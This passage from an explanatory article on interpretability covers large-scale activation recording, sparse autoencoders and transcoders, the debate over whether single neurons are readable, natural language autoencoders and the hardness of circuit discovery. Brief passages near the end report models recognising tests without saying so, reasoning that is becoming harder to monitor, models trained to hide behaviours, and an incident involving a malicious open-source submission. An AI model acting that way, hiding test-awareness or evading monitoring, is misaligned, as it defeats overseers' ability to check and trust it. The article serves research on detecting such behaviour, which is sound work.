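Goodfire avoided several of these obstacles by recording K2 Thinking only while it read text. A model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel, but it writes one token at a time. To record the model's own writing, researchers can feed the finished text back in as input. The activations should be the same as during writing, apart from rounding, because they depend only on the tokens so far. Pre-recorded graphs mainly speed up writing, so Goodfire could do without them. It also placed its recording step just after the eight processors had combined their results, so it didn't have to assemble the vectors from parts.

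The remaining problem was moving the vectors off the GPU without pausing the model. The forward pass copies each batch of vectors into a staging buffer, a reserved area of the GPU's own memory, and continues immediately. It adds a short note to a queue that records where the copy is, which tokens it covers and how to check that it is complete. A side thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the model on the server's main processor, works through the queue and moves the copies into the server's ordinary memory. Another thread separates each batch into its original texts, joins the pieces of split prompts, labels every vector with its position, and compresses and saves the result.

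This process handled 14,000 tokens a second on each eight-processor server. One layer of K2 Thinking produces 14,336 bytes per token, so each server had to save about 200 MB a second before compression, which an ordinary solid-state drive can manage. All 61 layers would produce 12 GB a second, more than most single drives can write.

A buffer only helps with temporary delays. If the program saves data more slowly on average than the model produces it, the buffer fills up, and the program must either discard data or slow the model down. Khatri tested both options with GPT-2 on a laptop, using a monitor that took about twice as long per token as the model did. Discarding data kept the model at full speed but made the monitor miss about half of the activations, while slowing the model down preserved all of them but reduced throughput by 53%.

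Ten servers, each processing 14,000 tokens a second, take 5.95 hours to process 3 billion tokens, which agrees with Goodfire's figure of six hours. The run uses about 480 processor-hours and costs roughly $1,400 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour.

Goodfire's comparisons with slower methods are less consistent. It says the job would take "over a year" at 100 tokens a second, but 3 billion tokens at that rate would take 347 days. It also says a more naive approach on the same hardware would take closer to a week, which works out at about 500 tokens a second for each of the ten servers. Goodfire's method is therefore 140 times as fast by one comparison and 28 times as fast by the other. Since Goodfire doesn't say how it measured either baseline, and has a commercial interest in the result, the speed of 14,000 tokens a second is a better guide to what the method can do than either ratio.

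### Recording every layer while a model writes

Desai and colleagues recorded far fewer tokens, but from every layer and while the model was generating text. They wanted to use the recordings for the logit lens, a method that computes vocabulary scores directly from the residual stream after a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. For example, given the text "The capital of France is", it might show the layer at which "Paris" becomes the top prediction.

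Desai and colleagues' method records every layer during a single forward pass for each new token, and calculates the vocabulary scores only after the model has finished generating text. This delay saves memory because the program can convert one layer at a time, keep the few highest scores and delete the rest. Llama-3.1-70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a full list of scores is nearly 16 times as long as the stream vector it comes from. The team reports that its design reduced the memory for activations by a factor of up to 7.

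The paper also reports that its tool was up to 41 times faster than an existing one when both ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same four processors. The existing tool ran at 0.6 tokens a second and the new one at 20 to 25. The existing tool reran the model for each of its 32 layers, so removing this repetition could explain most of the gain. A program that already records all layers in one pass would probably not see a similar improvement.

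The speed comparison covers only the 8-billion-parameter model, because the old tool ran out of memory on larger ones. The largest of the five models tested was Llama-3.1-70B, which wrote about 20 tokens a second. At that speed, generating 3 billion tokens would take nearly five years. None of the models was a mixture of experts, and the program handled one text at a time, so it didn't have to separate the activity of texts batched together. It also recorded activity only for the latest token at each step, which leaves out almost all of the prompt.

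The paper appears to need more checking. The caption of the table summarising the speeds of all five models still contains an instruction to replace dummy values with measured results. Another table gives steering results for layers 35 and 62 of Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't have that many layers. The memory calculation is sound, since anyone can repeat it, but the measured speeds need independent confirmation.

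### What is expensive and what is impossible

Recording every layer of K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens would produce 2 PB of compressed data, which would cost about $40,000 a month to store at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte. Moving the data is also slow. *eDIF* (2025) lists long downloads of activation data as a limitation even at the much smaller scale of a shared European research service.

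Researchers can often avoid storing every layer's activity by repeating the run when they need more. The 3 billion tokens take only about 12 GB at 4 bytes each. If researchers keep the texts and the weights, they can record another layer later for about the price of the first run, which in this example is far less than the price of storing all the layers for a month.

However, a repeated run on a serving engine may not match the first exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. An engine may add numbers in a different order when the mix of requests changes. The differences are usually tiny, but in a mixture of experts they can occasionally swap the experts ranked eighth and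 ninth, which changes which of the two the token uses. Researchers who need an exact repeat have to fix the batches as well as the weights and the text, and accept a slower run.

Another way to save storage is to analyse activations as the model produces them and keep only the results. Blum and colleagues ran sparse autoencoders inside the serving engine on four models, the largest with 123 billion parameters. With autoencoders on five layers, throughput fell by up to 29.9%, partly because the autoencoders took memory that the engine would otherwise have used for more requests. No comparable measurement exists for a model with a trillion parameters.

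Researchers can't record a model's activity on every possible text, because there are too many texts even of ten tokens. They have to choose a sample, and the recording can't show what the model would do on texts unlike any in that sample.

Testing every combination of parts is also impossible, even on one text. If Goodfire's ten servers could run experiments as fast as they recorded activity, they would process 1,400 copies of a 100-token text each second. At that rate, switching off each of K2 Thinking's 47 million neurons in turn would take about nine hours, and switching off every pair would take about 25,000 years. Attribution patching could narrow the search, but it needs gradients, and vLLM and SGLang run only forward passes. Computing gradients for a model this large requires different software and extra memory for the backward pass.

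## Turning recorded activity into descriptions people can read

A recording of a large model is useful only once somebody works out what the numbers mean, and people have time to look at only a tiny part of it. Kimi K2 Thinking, the trillion-parameter model that Goodfire recorded, has 47.3 million neurons in its experts. Examining each for one minute would take 788,000 hours, or about 394 years of full-time work.

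Researchers have tried to get around this by training a second network to sort the activity into clearer units and having language models write the descriptions. A method from May 2026 translates activity directly into sentences. In autumn 2026, a dispute began over whether the sorting had ever been necessary.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is real, single neurons are hard to read because each one takes part in many overlapping patterns. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to pull the patterns apart. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list f, with one number for each entry in a dictionary, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from the list:

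f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x̂ is the rebuilt vector, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are offsets. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one dictionary entry. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part grows as the rebuilt vector gets further from the original. The second grows with the total activity in the list, so it pushes most entries to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer nonzero entries but makes the rebuilt vector less accurate.

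Suppose a network stores three concepts in two numbers, using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced around a circle. An autoencoder can use these directions as both its dictionary entries and its encoder weights, with no offsets. If only the first concept is present, at strength 3, the activations are (3, 0). The encoder computes (3, −1.5, −1.5) and replaces the negative numbers with zero to get (3, 0, 0), from which the decoder rebuilds (3, 0) exactly. If the first two concepts are both present at strength 3, the activations are (1.5, 2.6) and the encoder gets (1.5, 1.5, 0), which is half the correct strength for each. The method therefore works best when overlapping concepts rarely occur together.

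The penalty also makes the estimated strengths too low. If a single entry is active with true strength 3 and estimated strength f, the loss is (3 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 3 − λ/2. A λ of 0.2 therefore gives 2.9 instead of 3. Some later designs avoid this by penalising the number of active entries instead of their total.

In 2023 Anthropic tried sparse autoencoders on a single-layer model. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, the announcement of the result, described the next main obstacle as "engineering rather than science". The following year Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One dictionary entry was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it, and when researchers strengthened that entry, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

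An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly, though, and the errors do more damage than they seem to. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace the residual stream at one layer with the rebuilt version, the model predicts text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He extrapolated to get this estimate, and it applied to the autoencoders of 2024. He thought many people had missed the problem because papers reported the damage on a linear scale, where a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. The first is much worse, because the last small improvements in a good model take most of the computing power.

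Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed in practical use. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary hosted by Stanford University, points out that they did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, the steering benchmark. The commentary also repeats the complaint that training them is more art than science.

### Transcoders and the cost of covering every layer

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a network but not what the next step does with it. A transcoder imitates that step, usually by learning to predict the output of a layer's feed-forward part from its input, again with only a few active entries (nuppal, 2026, *Tracing Feature Circuits*). Researchers can replace the feed-forward part with the transcoder and trace which entries in one layer activate which entries in the next. Attention needs other designs because it mixes information between tokens. To replace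 the whole of GPT-2, nuppal used one design for queries and keys, another for values and a third for the feed-forward parts. The query and key transcoders have about 10 to 20 active entries per token.

A concept can stay in the residual stream for many layers, and separate transcoders may each learn their own entry for it. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this duplication by letting one entry contribute to the feed-forward output of its own layer and of every later layer. Each of those layers needs its own table of decoder weights. In a model with L layers, the first layer's entries need L tables, the second layer's need L − 1, and so on, which adds up to

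L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1) / 2

Doubling the depth therefore roughly quadruples the number of tables. Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and needs 351 tables, while Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and would need 1,953. Google DeepMind has released cross-layer transcoders only for the 1B model and the smaller 270M model, likely partly because of this growth.

K2 Thinking has 61 layers and would need 1,891 tables. With 100,000 dictionary entries per layer and a stream 7,168 numbers wide, the decoders alone would have

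1,891 × 100,000 × 7,168 = 1.36 trillion weights

which is more than the model itself. Ordinary sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of that size would have about 87 billion weights across all the layers. A dictionary of 100,000 entries isn't even generous, given that each mixture-of-experts layer has 788,000 neurons.

Google DeepMind has published the largest collections of these tools. Its first, Gemma Scope (2024), mainly covered models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. To train it, the team stored about 22.5 PB (20 PiB) of activations. Gemma Scope 2 required 110 PB, nearly five times as much. Storing that much for a month would cost $2.2 million at the $20 per terabyte assumed earlier. The tools in the second collection have over a trillion trained parameters in total, more than 20 times as many as the Gemma 3 models they describe, the largest of which has 27 billion. Nobody has published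 a comparable collection for a model with a trillion parameters, and Goodfire's recording of K2 Thinking covered only one layer.

### Language models that label neurons

A finished dictionary is a list of unnamed directions. Dictionaries with 100,000 entries for each layer of K2 Thinking would have 6.1 million entries in total, and naming them at one a minute would take a person 51 years of full-time work. Language models now do most of the naming.

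OpenAI introduced the basic procedure in 2023, for neurons rather than dictionary entries. GPT-4 read texts in which each token was labeled with the neuron's activation, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then received only the description and another text, and estimated the neuron's activation on each token. The description got a high score if the estimates rose and fell with the real activations. For instance, if the real activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 1 and the estimates are 0, 7, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.99.

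*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, reports that only about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure. Also in 2023, researchers at Anthropic scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did. These results helped to persuade researchers that they had to sort a network's activity before anyone could read it. But a low score can also mean that the neuron has a clear job and the description missed it.

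### Whether single neurons were readable all along

Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, helped establish the view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He now argues that he and others misread the evidence. The most famous case was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes it detects a V shape that both share, according to a Newsroom America article (2026) that summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. He also withdraws an example that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons for later neurons to recover. He writes that no later neuron uses that combination and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second case.

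He has more direct evidence from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost no neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. After he added architectural improvements from later networks, without changing the size or the training data, 99 to 100% of them were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger network has several for different kinds of car. The small versions were not full of the strange mixtures we would expect if networks combined unrelated concepts when they ran out of neurons.

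Some neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata thinks these responses mostly grew out of one another during training, a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

His claims about language models count neuron poles rather than whole neurons. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies the stream by two sets of incoming weights instead of one. With g and u for the two totals, the activation is

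a = SiLU(g) × u

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The activation is SiLU(g) times u, so if g is 4 and u is 3, it is about 12. If u is −3 instead, the activation is about −12, and the neuron adds its outgoing weights to the stream with their signs reversed. These positive and negative sides are the neuron's two poles, and they can have different roles.

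In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Another 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3.

The models, the tools and the standard all changed between the two studies, so the jump from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much easier neurons have become to read. Cammarata acknowledges that the result depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes, and he asks readers not to take the score too precisely. He also explains that poor tools can make a neuron look harder to read than it is. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs until his team noticed that it often fires when the word "boat" is about to come next. A tool that looks only at earlier words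 will miss this pattern.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to neurons before Cammarata did. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and they built a method for tracing circuits through those neurons. Their finding is consistent with results on the *MIB* benchmark, where ordinary neurons did as well as dictionary entries.

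### Testing the claim on language models

In November 2026, Cammarata and four colleagues published more systematic tests. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. The researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero in each forward pass, which increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from the small share of tokens on which it fires strongly.

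Each time a neuron fired strongly, researchers traced which earlier components caused it and which later ones used the result, then grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Counting modes this way is less subjective than asking whether a list of texts has a common theme, because two texts that look unrelated may drive the same computation.

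They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions by giving them to a second model. With a description, the second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the neuron was ablated, putting these simulated values into the network repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitute could repair. The second model could also write texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

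Even a description with 95% accuracy can produce mostly false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and its description gives the right answer 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. In 100,000 passages, someone using the description would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag nearly 5,000. The simulation is a harder test because the description has to be good enough to replace the neuron inside the network.

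Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the residual stream, as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They read a neuron's outgoing weights with the J-lens, which estimates how a vector in a middle layer would change the words the model produces later. The J-lens does this by averaging gradients over many tokens, but some of the gradients are noisy enough to spoil the average (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

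One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why a description should cover a neuron's effects as well as what activates it. The neuron fires in two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password cracking and one about the Gospels. In both cases it pushes the model's output toward "John", because the answers are the program John the Ripper and the apostle John. An earlier automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention the name.

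A neuron always adds some multiple of the same vector, so one that served two unrelated concepts should tend to add both whenever it fires. Shone and Dunlap found that this happened in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. Making a model forget a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. The J-lens expresses everything in words, so these tests may miss contributions that don't correspond to any word.

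Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for safety work in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons they picked detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained vectors, which is a good result because neurons need no extra training. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models trained to have them.

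### How many readable neurons an explanation would need

Critics have mostly questioned how much follows from readable neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needed to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In every family of ordinary models (not mixture-of-experts), the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold. The last column of the table shows how long a person would take to examine the needed neurons in the largest model, at one minute each.

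| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Reading time, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 2.4 years |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 1.6 years |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 0.9 years |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 years |

Even if every neuron had a perfect description, reading the descriptions of those behind a single token of Gemma 3 27B's output would take more than two years. Explaining one particular choice may require far fewer descriptions, since many of these neurons probably handle routine tasks such as grammar, but someone would still have to find the relevant neurons.

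inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's test had left one group of neurons untouched, those in the expert that every token uses. With that expert included, the test kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. A version that ranks all the neurons together needs 12% for the same loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent tidiness came from the router, the component that chooses experts for each token. A neuron can look selective simply because it only ever receives certain tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this on the model Goodfire used, or tested the 90% figure.

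Other researchers were more sceptical. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. Hilton's is about how much of a model's working people can explain, while Cammarata's is about how many of its parts have a recognisable job, and people may know what the parts do without understanding how the whole model works.

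The evidence against superposition in neurons is fairly good by now, since several groups have reached this result by different methods, although Goodfire sells interpretability tools and has an interest in the conclusion. There is much less evidence about the largest models. Cammarata said the companion paper would cover Kimi K3 in more detail, but all of that paper's sparsity figures come from the 35-billion-parameter model.

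### Translating activations into sentences

Even if researchers could read the neurons, they would still need a way to read the residual stream. In each mixture-of-experts layer of K2 Thinking, 788,000 neurons write to a stream only 7,168 numbers wide, so their outputs have to overlap. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that networks compress concepts this way in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference.

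*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method that, like a sparse autoencoder, compresses an activation vector into a description and rebuilds the vector from it. The description is a few paragraphs of ordinary text. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* contrasts this text with the output of earlier tools, which only trained researchers could interpret.

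The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation vector replaces one token's vector, and writes the description. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the vector came from, and produces an approximation of the vector from the description alone. An unmodified copy writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a token, so the team first trains both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the texts that produced the activations. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions from which the reconstructor can closely approximate the original vector, while the reconstructor learns to produce closer approximations from those descriptions.

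The team measures success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the mean activation and 1 if it reproduces every activation perfectly. If the average squared distance from the mean is 0.5 and the reconstructor's average squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7. The summaries alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

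A good score doesn't guarantee a true description, because the training rewards only the reconstruction. The two copies could in principle develop a private code that looks like English but means something else. Starting from real summaries and penalising too much drift from that starting point was enough to keep the text readable, but the descriptions still contain false statements. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the verbaliser may name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes and check important claims by other means.

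One way to check a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the stream at that token. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd, but the result shows that the description had picked up something the model used to choose its rhyme.

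Anthropic also used the method in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user who wrote in English and mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when researchers replaced it with "champagne", so the word alone didn't explain the reply. According to the descriptions, the model was treating the user as someone whose first language was Russian. This led the team to training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies were still in the original language. The faulty data confirmed the team's suspicion, so the audit didn't depend on the descriptions being right in every detail.

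Such confirmation isn't available when researchers want to know whether a model recognised a test without writing that it had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only check whether the measurements changed as expected. The descriptions mentioned tests more often for evaluation transcripts than for real conversations, and less often after researchers had rewritten the evaluations to be more realistic. This is reasonable evidence, but there is another possible explanation. An activation carries information about the text, and the verbaliser, a capable language model, might infer from it that the text looks like a test even if the model under study never did. Suppressing the activity and watching for a change in behaviour, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, can help distinguish between these explanations.

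In a broader test, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Agents that could read the descriptions did better than agents with other tools, and they could succeed without seeing the training data that had caused the problem.

Natural language autoencoders save the reader from interpreting a list of dictionary entries, but describing every token of a text still produces more than people have time to read, because each token gets a few paragraphs. For the language problem, the team searched the descriptions automatically for names of languages, and the auditing agents read the descriptions themselves.

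### Why two leading teams gave up on full reverse-engineering

For several years, much of this work aimed to take a network apart completely and explain how all the pieces produce its behaviour. Two of the best-known teams have since moved away from that aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues, announced that Google DeepMind's team had switched from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. The team wanted to choose problems that suited its skills and to measure progress by experiment. Earlier that year it had reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler detectors at recognising harmful requests. A team that judges its tools by such tasks has little reason to use another 110 PB of data to build better dictionaries.

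Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks' mechanisms, but now prefers work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Methods that read activations directly could provide the missing information. Another reason is that incidents like the one at AISI are becoming more common, and investigators need to find out what drove the model's decisions.

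These reasons concern urgency and don't prove that full reverse-engineering can't work. The new evidence about neurons appeared mostly after DeepMind's decision and only weeks before Anthropic's announcement, and it could still make the older project more attractive. But an investigator with a few weeks to explain one malicious submission to an open-source project needs to find the handful of facts that influenced it, and doesn't need to explain the model's other 47 million neurons.

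## Questions that complete access does not settle

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what neuroscientists would still have to work out if they could record and alter every neuron in a brain at will. Researchers who study artificial networks already face this question. Better methods may help with some of the remaining problems, but some of the obstacles are mathematical.

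### A chip with every transistor in view

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the experiment on a machine that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502. This 1970s processor ran the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced all its wiring, much as biologists did for the worm *C. elegans*. The resulting simulation covers 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that make up the chip. It is accurate enough to run the original games and produces about 1.5 GB of data a second.

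We know what a good explanation of this chip looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. The part that adds numbers is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each. They then checked whether standard neuroscience analyses led to this explanation.

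The researchers disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and counted a game as lost if the chip no longer drew the first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Another 200 each stopped two games when disabled, and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to one more than the chip's 3,510 transistors.) No transistor specialises in a game, so it would be wrong to call any of the 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor". Each does a small job, such as part of an addition, that one game needed before its first frame and the others did not.

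The other analyses had similar problems:

| What they analysed | What they found | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Groups of transistors with similar connections | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Single transistors | A few responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | None of the five examples shown relates directly to brightness |
| Average activity of regions | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
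| Whether one region's activity predicts another's | Some true influences, such as registers on the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall, the analysis missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Six patterns summarising all the transistors | Some patterns followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | The patterns did not reveal how the chip processes information |

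The methods found real structure, but not the instruction cycle or how gates combine into adders. More data would not have helped, because Jonas and Kording already had all of it.

There are good reasons not to apply this result directly to neural networks. The Atari reads each game from a cartridge, so nothing in the processor's wiring is specific to Donkey Kong, whereas a network's weights hold both its machinery and what it has learned. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, adds that engineers design a computer in separate layers, so a game's programmer need not think about transistors. Training adjusts a whole network gradually to improve its outputs, which may tie its parts more closely to the things it deals with. That would explain why researchers have found many neurons with a recognisable function in language models, though they dispute how many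 there are. Jonas and Kording themselves advise scepticism about generalising from processors to brains.

Jonas and Kording's experiments were fairly crude. They observed the chip only while games were starting up, and they say that disabling transistors would have taught them much more if they could have controlled which code the chip was running at each moment. Researchers can do something close to this with a language model by patching activations between two texts that differ in one fact. The study therefore gives strong reason to be wary of correlations and of removing parts one at a time, but weaker reason to be wary of newer methods. Jonas and Kording also remark that if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. A researcher without such a hint has to search without knowing which components to expect.

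### Searching for the smallest responsible part

Researchers often want the smallest set of components that produces a behaviour. The obvious method is to try every set. Each component is either in a set or out of it, so a network of n components has 2ⁿ sets. For n = 1,000 that is

2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.07 × 10³⁰¹

The table shows how long testing them would take at 1,400 runs a second, the rate estimated earlier for short texts on Goodfire's ten servers.

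| Size of set | Number of sets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Under a second |
| 2 | 499,500 | 6 minutes |
| 3 | 166 million | 33 hours |
| 5 | 8.3 trillion | 187 years |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 6 trillion years |
| Any | 1.07 × 10³⁰¹ | 2 × 10²⁹⁰ years |

A problem can have a huge number of possible solutions and still be easy to solve. There are far more than 10³⁰¹ ways to order 1,000 names, but a computer can alphabetize them almost instantly because it doesn't have to check every ordering. The difficulty of searching for circuits depends on whether there is a similar shortcut.

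*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that many problems of finding circuits in a network probably have no fast method that always solves them. The paper studies networks made only of layers of neurons, like the feed-forward parts of a transformer. One of the problems is to find, for a given network and a single input, a set of neurons within a size limit that produces the same output on its own. This problem is NP-complete, which means that a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but a fast method that always finds one would also lead to fast solutions for a large family of other difficult problems. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

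The same holds for finding a small set of neurons that changes the output when an experimenter removes them, holds them at a fixed value or patches them. Having few layers in the network does not help, and neither does accepting an approximate answer, in any of the five senses of "approximate" that Adolfi and colleagues considered. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a mismatch on all of those inputs. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, had reached a similar conclusion about abstract models of biological networks, even after assuming away many of the practical obstacles that neuroscientists face.

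### Questions with fast answers

Some more modest questions are easy to answer. A researcher can find neurons that respond to every picture in one set and to none in another by running all the pictures through the network and checking each neuron separately. They can also test whether a behaviour on a known input survives the removal of any combination of neurons from a small group, since ten neurons have only 1,024 combinations.

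Adolfi and colleagues also show that a computer can quickly find what they call a quasi-minimal circuit. This is a set of neurons that reproduces the output, along with one identified neuron in the set whose removal would change that output. One way to find it is to remove neurons from the network in a fixed order until the output changes. The last neuron removed is the essential one, and the circuit consists of that neuron and all those still in place. This takes at most 1,000 runs for 1,000 neurons, provided that removing everything would change the output. But the circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing, because the search stops and returns the whole network if the first neuron removed is essential.

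A well-known automatic method from 2023 also removes one component at a time and discards each one whose removal has little effect. Adolfi and colleagues think such methods often give useful results because they are good at finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would also explain why the circuits can contain unnecessary parts or stop matching the model on new inputs.

The proofs are about the worst case. If NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm, as is widely believed, then no fast method works on every network, but a particular trained network may have structure that makes the search easy. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that this happens often, since existing methods give inconsistent results in practice. They also point out that we can translate several of the single-input problems into satisfiability, a standard logic problem for which good programs exist. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*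 (2026) is one paper on automatic circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

For many purposes, a researcher doesn't need the smallest circuit. On some tasks in the *MIB* benchmark, fast methods found small circuits that preserved almost all of Llama-3.1-8B's preference for the right answer. Computational hardness matters more to a researcher who needs a guarantee, for example that switching off certain neurons will block every route by which the network could produce a dangerous behaviour. This requires a set containing at least one neuron from every circuit capable of producing the behaviour, and Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small set of this kind is hard.

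### Two exact explanations of one network

Even a complete search might not end with a single explanation. The exclusive-or network from the beginning has two neurons, with activations a₁ and a₂, and its output is

y = a₁ − 2a₂

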